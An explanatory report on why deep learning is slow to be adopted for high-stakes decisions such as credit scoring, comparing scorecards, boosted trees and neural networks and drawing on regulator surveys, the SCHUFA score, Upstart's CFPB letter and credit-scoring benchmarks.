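# Transparency and explainability of deep learning in high-stakes business decisions

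## How a lender scores an applicant and what makes a model opaque

Deep learning is a kind of machine learning that fits a neural network, a long sequence of simple calculations arranged in layers, to past examples. These networks often predict well, but people who inspect one can seldom tell why it produced a particular result. That matters most when serious decisions depend on a prediction, such as whether a family gets a mortgage, whom a company hires, or how much capital a bank holds against losses. Researchers and practitioners often cite this opacity as the reason firms have been slow to use deep learning for such decisions.

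Lending is the clearest case for examining the claim. According to *AI FAQS*, a guide by the American research organisation FinRegLab, legal requirements are stricter for consumer credit than for other uses of models in finance, because a wrong prediction puts the lender's capital at risk and can lead it to refuse a loan to someone who would have repaid it. Lenders have also long used models simple enough to read, which can be compared with neural networks.

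### From credit record to decision

A lender usually starts with the applicant's credit record, which shows the accounts the person holds, how much of each credit limit they use, and whether they have paid on time. A model uses the record to estimate the probability of default, the chance that the applicant will fail to repay within a fixed period. Developers build the model from past loans whose outcomes the lender knows, assuming that new applicants will behave as similar borrowers did before.

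The lender then applies its own policy to the prediction. According to FinRegLab, lenders group applicants into tiers by predicted risk, choose which tiers to approve based on market conditions and their tolerance for losses, and often charge the riskier tiers more. The simplest policy approves applicants on one side of a single cutoff and refuses the rest. The lender chooses the cutoff separately from the model, so if it becomes worried about the economy, it can refuse more applicants without changing the model.

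Credit models usually add up log odds rather than probabilities, because a probability must stay between 0 and 1 and a sum might not. The odds of default are the chance of default divided by the chance of no default, and the log odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. Log odds of zero mean an even chance, and negative log odds mean that default is less likely than repayment. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, work through a case in which one more piece of information raises an applicant's risk from 10 to 20 percent. The odds rise from 1 to 9 to 1 to 4, a factor of 2.25, so the log odds rise by 0.81. The same increase in log odds would raise a 50 percent risk to 69 percent, but a 1 percent risk to only about 2.2 percent.

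Consider an invented lender that looks at three facts about each applicant, recorded as 1 if true and 0 if not: high card use (U), a recent missed payment (M) and a short credit history (Y). Its model is

log odds of default = −4 + 1.0U + 1.2M + 0.6Y + 0.8UM

and it refuses any application that scores above −2, which corresponds to a default risk of about 12 percent. Only eight kinds of applicant are possible.

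| High card use (U) | Missed payment (M) | Short history (Y) | Log odds | Chance of default | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −4.0 | 1.8% | approve |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | −3.4 | 3.2% | approve |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −3.0 | 4.7% | approve |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | −2.8 | 5.7% | approve |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | −2.4 | 8.3% | approve |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −2.2 | 10.0% | approve |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −1.0 | 26.9% | refuse |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.4 | 40.1% | refuse |

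The applicant in the last row has all three marks against her. She scores −4 + 1.0 + 1.2 + 0.6 + 0.8 = −0.4, which corresponds to a 40 percent chance of default, so the lender refuses her. The last term in the formula, 0.8UM, is an interaction, which counts only when high card use and a missed payment occur together. High card use therefore adds 1.0 to the log odds for someone who has never missed a payment and 1.8 for someone who has. This means there is no single answer to how much her card use counted against her, even though the whole model fits on one line.

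Lenders usually compare models by their AUC ("area under the curve"), the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen non-defaulter. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose two past borrowers who defaulted had scores of −0.4 and −2.8, and three who repaid had −1.0, −3.4 and −4.0. The model ranks five of the six possible pairs of a defaulter and a non-defaulter correctly, so its AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If the lender added 1 to every applicant's log odds, every probability would change but the AUC would not. The AUC also doesn't depend on the lender's cutoff or the cost of a bad loan.

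### Scorecards, boosted trees and neural networks

The traditional credit model is the scorecard, which gives points for each characteristic of the applicant and adds them up. Developers usually derive the points from logistic regression, a statistical method that finds the weighted sum of characteristics that best predicts the log odds of default. In the version that Sudjianto and Burakov describe, each category of a characteristic receives a "weight of evidence", the logarithm of how common that category is among defaulters relative to non-defaulters. If 30 percent of past defaulters had high card use but only 10 percent of other borrowers did, the ratio is 3 and the weight of evidence is 1.1. Multiplying that figure by the regression's weight for card use gives the contribution to the log odds, which the lender then converts to points. If the lender sets 20 points to represent a doubling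 of the odds, a contribution of 1.0 comes to 29 points.

In March 2026 SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit bureau, launched a new score based on a scorecard that anyone can look up, as Fiedler (2026) reported in *Neuer SCHUFA-Score*. SCHUFA adds up points for twelve criteria on a scale from 100 to 999. Unlike with log odds of default, a higher number is better. A person with no payment defaults on file gets 264 points, while someone who has just settled one gets 100, rising to 135 a year after settlement and 152 from two years on. The age of the oldest bank contract adds up to 69 points, the age of the oldest credit card up to 81, and the time at the current address up to 94. A reader can calculate from these figures that a freshly settled default lowers the score by 164 points compared with having none on file, more than the 150 points available for the oldest bank contract and the oldest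 credit card combined.

A scorecard lets a person see the value of every characteristic and the exact sum that produced a given result. However, it can miss how characteristics interact. Sudjianto and Burakov point out that card use of 85 percent has the same weight of evidence in a fifteen-year file with no late payments as in a two-year file full of them. A plain scorecard therefore cannot include the 0.8UM term in the example unless a developer suspects the interaction and adds a combined characteristic by hand.

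Gradient-boosted trees find such interactions automatically. They are not deep learning, though people often discuss the two together. Each decision tree is a short series of yes-or-no splits that ends in a number. In an example from FinRegLab, the tree first separates loans under $100,000 from larger ones, then splits each group by the number of credit cards. Fewer than five cards means low risk for the smaller loans, and fewer than three means low risk for the larger ones. A single tree this small predicts crudely, so boosting combines many. It starts with the same log odds for everybody and compares the resulting probabilities with what past borrowers did. It then fits a small tree to the errors, adds part of that tree's correction, and repeats the process on the remaining errors. A tree that splits on card use and then on missed payments can add an extra 0.8 to the log odds only on the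 branch where both occur.

Suppose the finished model has 500 trees with three levels of splits each. A credit analyst can read any one of them in seconds. But an applicant's score is the starting value plus 500 numbers, one from each tree, and card use may appear in 200 of those trees, alongside different variables each time. No line in the model shows how much card use contributes to the score. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning*, a 2020 survey, notes more generally that when a model has a very large number of simple rules, a person cannot work out its decision by thought alone.

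A neural network begins with the same inputs. Each unit, or "neuron", in the first layer multiplies the inputs by weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple curve or threshold. The results become the inputs of the next layer, and the last layer produces the log odds. Training adjusts all the weights together, in many small steps, to reduce errors on past loans. A network is deep if it has several layers between input and output. A network with a single layer can be equivalent to logistic regression, as FinRegLab observes, so a neural network is not necessarily hard to read.

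One hidden neuron can represent the interaction in the example. It computes U + M − 1 and replaces any negative result with zero. Its output is 1 when high card use and a missed payment occur together and 0 otherwise, and the next layer multiplies that output by 0.8. An analyst could reasonably label this neuron "heavy borrowing plus payment trouble". Neurons in trained networks are seldom this easy to label. They compute latent features, which are quantities that appear in neither the credit record nor the prediction. FinRegLab gives the hypothetical example of a model whose three most important latent features all depend on the applicant's total debt, number of cards and credit score. The effect of debt alone is then very difficult to trace, because debt affects the prediction through all three features and is combined with the other inputs in each.

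Size makes a model more opaque. A modest network with 100 inputs and three hidden layers of 100 neurons has just over 30,000 weights. Usually nobody can say in credit terms what a given weight is for, or how changing it would affect another applicant's score, even though anyone with the model file can inspect every weight and a computer can reproduce any applicant's score exactly.

### Secrecy, training and complexity

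Writers use "transparency", "interpretability" and "explainability" with overlapping meanings, and FinRegLab notes that transparency and explainability have no uniformly accepted definitions. It helps to distinguish them. Transparency is openness about what a model is, what data it uses, and how its developers built and tested it. A model is interpretable if its form is simple enough for people to read its workings directly. Explainability is the degree to which somebody can give reasons for a model's outputs, either by reading the model or by applying a separate technique after training. Reasons produced by a separate technique are called a post-hoc explanation.

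Transparency, interpretability and explanation can each exist without the other two. A bank that published its whole neural network, including the weights, would be transparent about a model that nobody can interpret. A bureau that keeps a twelve-line scorecard secret has an interpretable model but is not transparent about it. Human judgement is a case of explanation without transparency or interpretability. As Lipton (2016) observes in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, people give reasons for their decisions, but the process by which they decide may be distinct from the process by which they explain.

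In *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three reasons a model can be opaque to someone: deliberate secrecy, the person's lack of technical training, and complexity that makes the model hard to understand even for a trained person with full access.

SCHUFA still provides examples of secrecy after its reform. The bureau calls its new score completely transparent, and *Schufa* (Schaaf, 2026) reports that since 20 November 2026 it has had to disclose what influences the score most. Yet *Neuer Schufa-Score* (Hesse, 2026) reports that in September two German news organisations, NDR and the Süddeutsche Zeitung, found that the bureau also runs other models, including a separate score for mortgages. ntv's *Bericht* (2026) described these as invisible scores. SCHUFA rejected the charge of opacity, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Schufa verteidigt neuen Score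 gegen Kritik an Intransparenz* (2026). Whoever is right, disclosure would settle the dispute, because it concerns what SCHUFA reveals about the models rather than their form.

It is harder to establish whether lack of training makes the new SCHUFA score opaque. SCHUFA maintains that people can calculate the score without any statistical expertise. The federation of German consumer organisations, vzbv, collected complaints that its advice centres received between March and May 2026. Its report *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026) describes people who could not work out why their rating had fallen from "excellent" to "acceptable" when their finances had not changed. Advisers picked out these striking cases, and vzbv warns that they do not show how common the problem is. The complaints also differ in kind. The man who asked what his flat had to do with his finances understood that his address counted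 but objected to it. Others had asked SCHUFA to explain their own case and received a general description of the procedure. Still, the complaints make it doubtful that publishing a points table is enough for people to understand their own scores.

Complexity is the source of opacity that matters for the claim about deep learning. Publishing the model or studying statistics does not remove it. The engineers who trained the network with 30,000 weights have all its files and the relevant expertise, but they still cannot tell by inspecting it why it scored one applicant at −0.4.

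### What it means to be able to read a model

Lipton replaced the loose word "interpretable" with three more definite tests. A model is simulatable if a person can take the inputs and parameters and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation that leads to the prediction. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. The third test, algorithmic transparency, concerns the training procedure, for instance whether one can prove that it will reach a unique solution on new data. Researchers still sort models this way. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), for example, uses the same three headings and limits the depth of its decision trees to keep them simulatable.

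The example lender's formula easily passes the first two tests, and SCHUFA's points table more or less passes them too. The 500 boosted trees fail the simulation test, although Lipton distinguishes the size of a model from the work needed for one prediction. The trees have up to 4,000 end points, but scoring one applicant means following only 1,500 splits and adding 500 numbers. A clerk could do that in a day or two and confirm the total, but would learn little about why the applicant got that score. The deep network fails both tests because its hidden neurons have no agreed meaning, and Lipton adds that its training procedure lacks the guarantees available for linear models.

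*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a widely used survey, treats the tests as nested, so that a simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. That seems too simple, because if a lender replaced the names of a scorecard's twelve lines with code numbers, a person could still do the sum without knowing what any line meant.

Lipton concluded that no type of model is inherently easy to interpret. A linear model with thousands of inputs, an unwieldy list of rules or a very deep tree could each be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Even a short linear model can mislead. For example, the weight that links vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes age. FinRegLab likewise finds that some machine-learning models used in underwriting are not much more complex than the ones they replaced. These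 findings complicate any simple contrast between scorecards and networks, but the large networks that people mean by deep learning are still opaque.

### The argument that opacity holds firms back

The claim about slow adoption rests on five premises, which people rarely set out together:

1. Deep learning predicts better than the models firms now use.
2. People cannot read a deep network.
3. High-stakes decisions carry duties to give reasons and to understand the model. In the United States, for example, a lender owes a refused applicant an adverse action notice, a statement of the main reasons.
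4. Post-hoc explanations, such as Shapley values, which divide a score among its inputs, do not meet those duties.
5. Interpretable models, such as those that add up one readable curve per input, give up the accuracy.

Therefore firms hold back from deep learning in these decisions.

A FinRegLab guide, whose sources run to about 2021, concludes that trade-offs between performance and transparency have limited the use of neural networks in underwriting. It adds, more tentatively, that post-hoc techniques raise questions about when a lender can trust them, and that constraining a model may reduce its performance. Garouani, Mothe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*, also describe opacity as a barrier to high-stakes adoption, but they report that researchers still disagree about whether accuracy and interpretability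 conflict. Older evidence that interpretability influences the choice of model comes from a 2011 technical report, cited by Lipton, in which FICO, the company behind the best-known American credit scores, named interpretability as a reason for using logistic regression.

The argument fails in a different way depending on which premise is false. If deep learning predicts no better than the methods lenders already have, they lose nothing by not using it, and opacity explains very little of why they don't. If post-hoc explanations satisfy the law and the supervisors, a network's opacity doesn't prevent lenders from using it. If interpretable models are just as accurate, lenders may well avoid deep networks because they are opaque, but nobody loses anything as a result.

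Boosted trees also pose a problem for the argument. They too are opaque in the sense that matters here, and SCHUFA says it currently uses gradient tree boosting, alongside logistic regression, for credit scoring. If lenders accept one kind of model that people cannot read, opacity alone cannot be why they reject another. SCHUFA's use of boosted trees also means that "the models firms now use" in the first premise may already include them, and they are much harder for deep learning to beat than a scorecard.

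Even if all five premises were true, something other than opacity might be the main reason lenders are slow to adopt neural networks. FinRegLab notes that these networks can need vast amounts of data and long training, and any new model requires new systems and new approvals. SCHUFA's new score is also spreading slowly, although it is published and doesn't have the same opacity problem. SCHUFA reports that around 25 percent of the companies that used its older industry scores have adopted the new one, and that banks can generally switch only after notifying their supervisor and obtaining its approval.

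## Where deep learning is used for decisions and where it is not

Whether firms have been slow to adopt deep learning depends on which uses are counted. In a survey British regulators published in October 2026, 86 percent of financial firms reported using artificial intelligence, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). But a bank counts as a user if its staff draft emails with a chatbot or if it prices loans with boosted trees. The argument about opacity concerns a narrower set of uses, in which deep networks determine, or largely determine, whether an applicant gets a loan or a job, what a customer pays for insurance, or how much capital a bank holds.

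### What the surveys count

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority survey the firms they regulate about AI every two or three years. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) covers 118 firms, 50 of them UK banks. Gradient-boosted trees made up 32 percent of the uses these firms reported. Transformers, the kind of deep network behind language models, came second with 10 percent. Random forests, which average many decision trees, and single decision trees followed closely. The rest included older kinds of neural network and linear models.

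Those shares cover all kinds of uses, from sorting documents to pricing risk, and the regulators did not break them down by type of decision. Firms rated 62 percent of their uses as low in materiality and 16 percent as high, where materiality means the effect on customers, business decisions and the firm's own solvency. They reported some automated decision-making in 55 percent of uses but full autonomy in 2 percent.

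The 2026 edition had responses from 196 firms, 105 of which completed the full questionnaire. DIGIT reports that generative AI, meaning deep networks that produce text, images or code, now makes up 56 percent of all reported systems. By this count, deep learning is already the most common form of AI in British finance. However, Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, reports that the share of systems rated high in materiality fell from 16 to about 7 percent, even though their number rose. The total must therefore have more than doubled, partly because more firms answered, and nearly all the growth must have been in systems that firms consider less important.

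Adoption figures also depend heavily on which firms are surveyed. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* cites another official survey, from early 2025, in which only 21 percent of firms in finance and real estate had adopted AI, compared with about 75 percent in the regulators' 2024 survey. Across the economy, large firms adopt AI at more than twice the rate of small ones, which probably explains much of the gap.

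European figures are more relevant here because the European Central Bank (ECB) asks separately about credit scoring and fraud detection. KPMG's *Innovation drive* cites ECB data showing that over 85 percent of significant banks, the large ones that the ECB supervises directly, use AI of some kind. Far fewer use it for credit scoring. The ECB's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025) describes meetings with 13 banks between May and August 2025. Ten of them used AI for credit scoring, about 67 percent of all significant banks with such a system in operation. Ten used it for fraud detection, about 26 percent of all significant banks with a system for that purpose. By these percentages, roughly 15 significant banks use AI for credit scoring and 38 use it for fraud detection, or about 14 and 35 percent of the 110 that reported for 2024.

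Even those 15 banks mostly do not use deep learning to score applicants. Singh, Schupbach and colleagues (2025) report in *AI's impact on banking* that the 13 banks in the workshops relied mainly on tree-based models for both credit scoring and fraud detection, and used neural networks mainly for fraud detection. They warn against generalising from these banks. Still, very few large euro-area banks probably score loan applicants with a deep network.

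Unclear definitions make all these counts less precise. Singh and colleagues note that nobody has yet settled whether logistic regression counts as AI under the European Union's AI Act, so a bank with a decades-old scorecard may or may not count as a user. The European Banking Authority (EBA)'s *Risk Assessment Questionnaire* (2026) lists "supervised learning" and "deep learning" as separate techniques, although a network that learns from past loans is an example of both. For the United States, FinRegLab's *Explainability and Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* describes the use of machine learning in underwriting as still emerging, and transparency as a "critical threshold question" for lenders and regulators.

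### Card fraud and loan applications

Banks have screened card payments with neural networks since the early 1990s. HNC Software launched its Falcon system in 1992 to score each payment for likely fraud while the shop waits for approval. FICO bought HNC in 2002 and has since sold neural networks for fraud detection alongside much simpler credit scores. A lack of skill with neural networks therefore cannot explain why its credit scores stayed simple.

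A bank learns of its mistakes faster in fraud detection than in lending. If a card issuer handles 10 million payments a day and one in 2,000 is fraudulent, it has 5,000 frauds a day, most of which customers report within weeks. A lender that makes 20,000 loans a year, of which 3 percent default, has 600 defaults from a whole year's lending and must wait another year or two to count them. It never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid. The card issuer therefore has far more examples to train a network on, and it can tell within a month or so whether the network beats the old model and switch back if it doesn't.

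Individual errors do less harm in fraud detection too. A customer whose payment the bank wrongly blocks can usually confirm it by text message and try again, while an applicant wrongly refused a mortgage may lose the house they hoped to buy. The lender loses money when it approves a borrower who defaults, but a mistaken refusal mostly harms the applicant, and the lender's missed profit never appears in its accounts. American law generally requires an adverse action notice when a lender refuses a mortgage, but not when it declines a single card payment.

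People also check the results differently in fraud detection and credit scoring. According to the ECB, fraud models raise alerts that human investigators follow up. An investigator can call the customer or look at the shop to judge a payment without understanding the neural network. Credit scoring models mostly support a human decision, but banks often automate decisions on small retail loans. Some banks count it as human involvement if someone only explains the decision to a customer who asks.

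All these differences favour neural networks in fraud detection, so comparing it with lending cannot show how much of the caution in lending comes from the duty to give reasons. Neural networks are more common in fraud detection than in credit scoring, as one would expect if opacity holds them back, because opacity matters less in fraud detection. But they have not replaced boosted trees there, and the ECB names gradient boosting as a typical technique. This suggests that opacity is not the only thing keeping neural networks out of credit scoring. They may also not predict much better than trees on this kind of data.

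### Insurance, hiring and bank capital

Other high-stakes decisions combine the same features in different ways. The table gives the usual position, which varies by country and firm.

| Decision | Usual models | When the outcome becomes known | Who bears a mistake | Who can demand reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking a card payment | Boosted trees, neural networks | Days to weeks | Bank or cardholder | Usually nobody, for a single payment |
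| Granting a loan | Scorecards, boosted trees | One year or more; never for refusals | Lender or applicant | Applicant and supervisor |
| Pricing car or home insurance | Generalised linear models, with some boosted trees | One year or more | Insurer or customer | Often the insurance regulator |
| Hiring | Vendors' tools, increasingly with language models | Months; never for rejected candidates | Employer or candidate | Mainly a court, in a discrimination case |
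| Setting a bank's capital | Regression models | Years, often not until a recession | Bank, depositors and the public | Supervisor, before the bank uses the model |

In the Bank of England's 2024 survey, 95 percent of insurers used AI, a higher share than in any other sector, and general insurance was among the areas with the most high-materiality uses. Insurance pricing, however, has traditionally relied on generalised linear models, the family that includes logistic regression. In many American states, insurers have to file their rating formulas with the regulator, which is easier if the formula fits in a table. The insurer has to explain the whole price list to the regulator, rather than one customer's premium.

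The most tightly supervised of these decisions is how much capital a bank must hold. Many large banks calculate this with internal models, which their supervisor must approve. KPMG's *Artificial intelligence in risk management* (2025) reports that the latest ECB guide accepts machine learning in such models if they meet the regulatory criteria. KPMG presents this as the point when AI stopped being a theoretical possibility, which suggests that banks had made little use of it for capital before. One reason for caution is the supervisor's demands, and another is that a model can look sound through a decade of good years and then fail in the first recession.

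Hiring is closer to what the opacity argument predicts. Rejected candidates can seldom demand an itemised list of reasons, and deep learning seems to be entering this field faster, even though the decision matters greatly to the candidate. In the 2024 survey, foundation models (large networks that firms adapt to many tasks) made up 28 percent of AI uses in human resources, against 17 percent across all areas. Outside suppliers provided 65 percent of human-resources uses, a larger share than in any other area. The survey covered only financial firms, and its human-resources figures do not show that networks are choosing whom to hire, because they include all personnel work, such as drafting job advertisements.

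### An early mover in lending

Upstart, an American company founded in 2012, is an example of a lender that adopted complex models early. It assesses applicants for partner banks, using education and employment as well as the credit record, and says it has moved from logistic regression to methods that include boosted trees and neural networks. In 2017 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which enforces federal consumer credit law, issued its first "no-action letter" to Upstart. CFPB staff said they did not currently intend to act against the company over its model under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which bans discrimination in lending. In return, Upstart agreed to share information about its decisions.

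In 2019 the CFPB published results that Upstart had supplied from a comparison of its model with a more traditional one. Upstart's model approved 27 percent more applicants, at average interest rates 16 percent lower. The agency renewed Upstart's no-action letter in 2020 but ended it in 2022 at the company's request. Upstart wanted to add many new variables to its model, and when the CFPB said it would need time to review them, the company chose to give up the letter rather than wait.

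Throughout this period, Upstart, like any American lender, had to ensure that refused applicants received reasons, and this requirement did not stop it from using the model. The friction with the CFPB concerned discrimination and the time needed to review changes. One company is weak evidence, and Upstart is unusual because it built its business around its models and had no older system to replace.

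### Language models and agents

Language models have billions of weights, so they are far more opaque than the network with 30,000 weights described earlier. Their rapid spread through banks is the strongest objection to the idea that opacity holds firms back, though how strong depends on what the banks let these models do.

Much of the recent growth is in agents, which are systems in which a language model plans a task and carries out the steps, for instance by searching records or filling in forms. In December 2025, The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025) reported that NatWest, Lloyds and Starling were preparing trials with retail customers, having previously used such systems in the back office. By the 2026 survey, 80 percent of the 105 firms that completed the full questionnaire had deployed agents. DIGIT gives the breakdown:

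| What the agents may do | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Support human decisions | 80% |
| Act within predefined rules | 46% |
| Act with some autonomy, but with human approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with little human involvement | 2% |

The most common agents helped with office work and programming. Only 16 percent of firms used agents for automated messages to customers, or 34 percent including firms that planned to. No more than 9 percent expected to use agents within the next year to execute trades, initiate payments or approve outcomes for customers.

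The EBA (2025) found that 55 percent of the EU banks it surveyed used general-purpose AI or agents in consumer-facing processes, such as notifying customers of suspicious activity. CIO Dive cites a June 2026 report by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, in which 62 percent of financial firms had deployed agents and 93 percent of those firms gave the agents autonomy. The 93 percent figure is hard to reconcile with the British 2 percent unless "autonomy" has a broader meaning in the report, perhaps including action within fixed rules.

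None of the 13 banks in the ECB's workshops used generative AI to score borrowers or detect fraud in mid-2025. For credit scoring, they cited development time, cost and concerns about trustworthiness as reasons, and they preferred systems tailored to their own loans. The concerns about trustworthiness may partly be about opacity. But time and cost would count against a language model even if its decisions were easy to explain, particularly when a boosted tree already scores borrowers well enough.

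Firms will buy opaque models, but they mostly use them where a person can check the result without knowing how the model produced it. For example, a lawyer can read a draft contract and correct it, whereas a lender cannot check an estimated default risk of 12 percent by looking at it. The lender finds out whether the borrower repays only a year or more later, and even then a single outcome does not show whether the estimate was right. An explanation is more valuable for that kind of output because the lender has little else to judge it by when making the decision.

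Yet banks also keep language models away from decisions they do not have to explain to an applicant. According to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news report based on the Financial Times, JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not allow AI to decide trades by itself. Profits and losses on a trade usually show up much sooner than a loan default, so the reluctance must have a source other than slow feedback, such as the size of the possible losses or the risk that many programs will react to similar signals at once.

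### How well firms understand their models

In the 2024 British survey, 46 percent of firms using or planning to use AI said they only partially understood the technologies they had, and 34 percent said they understood them completely. The Bank of England attributed the gaps largely to models from outside suppliers, which firms understood less well than their own, and this weakens the survey's support for the opacity argument. Wraight reports a similar difference in 2026, when 77 percent of respondents claimed deep knowledge of the AI systems they had developed themselves and 24 percent claimed it for third-party systems. For those third-party systems, 81 percent relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts.

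Much of this opacity comes from secrecy rather than complexity, and a supplier could reduce it by handing over documents and test results. Secrecy may well be the more pressing problem for banks, since third parties now supply 53 percent of the systems that firms rate as highly material, up from 35 percent in 2024.

Firms' confidence in their own systems deserves some skepticism. Most banks in the ECB's workshops said they could explain in detail how their systems reach decisions, but some could name only the main risk drivers behind an output, and the banks did not agree on what "explainable" means. In Britain, 81 percent of the firms using AI in 2024 used some explainability method. The most common were rankings of the inputs by importance, at 72 percent, and Shapley values, at 64 percent. Many firms evidently accept opaque models if they can apply a post-hoc explanation technique.

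### What firms say holds them back

The 2024 survey is also the best evidence on obstacles. Firms rated each constraint on AI from a list as large, medium or small. The table shows the constraints for which the Bank of England published figures in the survey's text, and the last column is the sum of the first two. The Consumer Duty is an FCA rule that requires firms to aim for good outcomes for retail customers.

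| Constraint | Large | Medium | Small | Large or medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of talent and skills | 25% | 32% | 24% | 57% |
| Transparency and explainability | 16% | 38% | 25% | 54% |
| Data protection and privacy rules | 23% | 29% | 10% | 52% |
| Safety, security and robustness | 19% | 32% | 30% | 51% |
| Resilience and cybersecurity rules | 12% | 22% | 17% | 34% |
| Consumer Duty and conduct rules | 5% | 21% | 23% | 26% |

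Explainability ranks second by the number of firms that found it at least a medium constraint, and fourth by the number that found it a large one. The Bank of England ranked it third among non-regulatory constraints. Firms seem to find it a common difficulty, but less often a severe one. The question covered every use of AI, so a firm worried about explaining loan refusals and a firm worried about a chatbot would have ticked the same box.

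*Show your workings*, an article on the trade news site Risk.net, offers more direct testimony about lending. It reports that difficulty explaining self-learning algorithms to regulators and senior managers continues to hold back machine learning in lending, most banks' core business. This closely matches the opacity argument and comes from people close to the decisions. However, it concerns machine learning as a whole, and some banks have since shown with boosted trees that the difficulty can be overcome.

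### Other reasons for delay

Other causes, such as existing systems and data management, could also explain the slow adoption. Banks in the ECB's workshops tended to run AI models alongside their older lending tools, at least at first, which means maintaining both. They also regarded running both as extra assurance about explainability, so the effects of existing systems and explainability concerns overlap. Singh and colleagues found that only a few banks effectively applied data-management standards in practice and adapted them to AI.

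Many firms also find it hard to measure the value of AI. In Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*, 55 percent of industry respondents had this difficulty, rising to 76 percent among large financial institutions. Forty percent reported higher profits from AI, while 43 percent saw no change. A manager who cannot measure the gain from a new credit model will find it hard to justify replacing one that works. Regulated firms are also reluctant because they remain answerable for their suppliers' systems, and Wraight reports that 54 percent of respondents had difficulty applying their model-risk rules to suppliers' models.

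In *AI and Central Banking* (2025), Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, puts more weight on organisation. He notes that the firms that adopted machine learning were mostly highly digitised from their founding, and that adoption took even them a long time. He expects generative AI to require substantial reorganisation too. He says core financial decisions must be well controlled, replicable, and numerically and legally precise as well as explainable, and that AI developers still struggle to some extent with all of these requirements. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan similarly argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that human and organisational change sets the pace of AI's effects in general.

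Organisational inertia explains a good deal, including why a chat assistant spreads faster than a new lending model. The assistant comes ready-made and can work beside the bank's existing systems, whereas the lending model needs years of the bank's own data and a place in its approval process. But inertia should slow every new kind of credit model about equally, so it does not easily explain why banks with the staff and computers to run neural networks for fraud detection have chosen boosted trees for credit scoring. That choice depends on something more specific to lending, either the duties a bank has when it refuses credit or the possibility that a deep network would not predict default any better than boosted trees.

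## How much accuracy deep learning adds

How well deep learning predicts default depends heavily on the data the lender gives it. Some lenders describe each applicant in a single row of a table, with columns such as card use and months since the last missed payment. Boosted trees were the leading models for this kind of data for about a decade, until some neural networks very recently overtook them by a small margin. Neural networks have a clearer advantage when they are given raw transactions or text, such as every payment into and out of an applicant's bank account or a loan officer's notes.

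### Tables, sequences and text

The columns of a credit table measure different things, such as income in dollars, months of credit history and number of missed payments. This suits decision trees, because a split works equally well whether income is in dollars or thousands of dollars, and a tree can leave out a column that doesn't help. A neural network computes weighted sums of the columns, so developers have to put the columns on similar scales first. Networks also tend to learn smooth relationships, whereas default risk can jump, for example at the first missed payment.

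In *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction*, Baesens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) also point out that columns have different meanings in different tables, which long prevented networks from applying what they had learned on one dataset to another. Networks for images don't have this problem, because an edge looks much the same in any photograph.

A table also loses information that a sequence keeps. Suppose two applicants both had an average bank balance of $1,000 over the past year. One's balance stayed close to $1,000, while the other's fell steadily from $2,000 to nothing. A column for the average balance makes them look identical. A developer can add a column for the trend, but has to think of it first. A network that reads the transactions in order can find such patterns itself. It also applies the same weights at every point in the sequence, so what it learns from a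 missing salary payment in March helps it recognise one in July. Words in a text and shapes in an image also recur in different places.

### Benchmarks up to 2021

In 2015 Lessmann and colleagues compared 41 methods on eight sets of consumer loans. By AUC, a conventional neural network ranked 16th on average, a random forest 15th and logistic regression 20th. Combinations of many different models took the top places. They also estimated the cost of wrong decisions under a range of assumptions about how much more a default costs than a lost customer. On average, the neural network reduced this cost by 3.4 percent compared with logistic regression, and the random forest by 5.7 percent.

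In 2021, Gunnarsson, vanden Broucke and colleagues extended the comparison to deep networks in *Deep Learning for Credit Scoring*. They ranked ten models on each of ten datasets, which contained between 690 and 150,000 loans each. The table shows the average ranks, where 1 is best. The profit measure estimates what a lender would earn by using the model, as a share of the amount lent.

| Model | Average rank by AUC | Average rank by profit |
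|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Random forest | 2.9 | 3.1 |
| Neural network, 1 hidden layer | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| Neural network, 3 hidden layers | 3.4 | 3.6 |
| Logistic regression | 4.1 | 3.8 |
| Neural network, 5 hidden layers | 5.8 | 5.6 |
| Single decision tree | 6.7 | 6.3 |
| Deep belief networks (an older design), 1 to 5 layers | 8.6 to 9.1 | 8.6 to 9.1 |

Extra layers did not help, and the network with five hidden layers ranked below logistic regression. Ranks don't measure the size of a difference, so Gunnarsson and colleagues also estimated the probability that two models' AUCs differed by more than 0.01. They found a 99 percent probability that XGBoost was better than the five-layer network by that margin, and a 73 percent probability that there was no practical difference between XGBoost and the network with one hidden layer. They suggest that most credit datasets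 have too few loans for a deep network to learn from.

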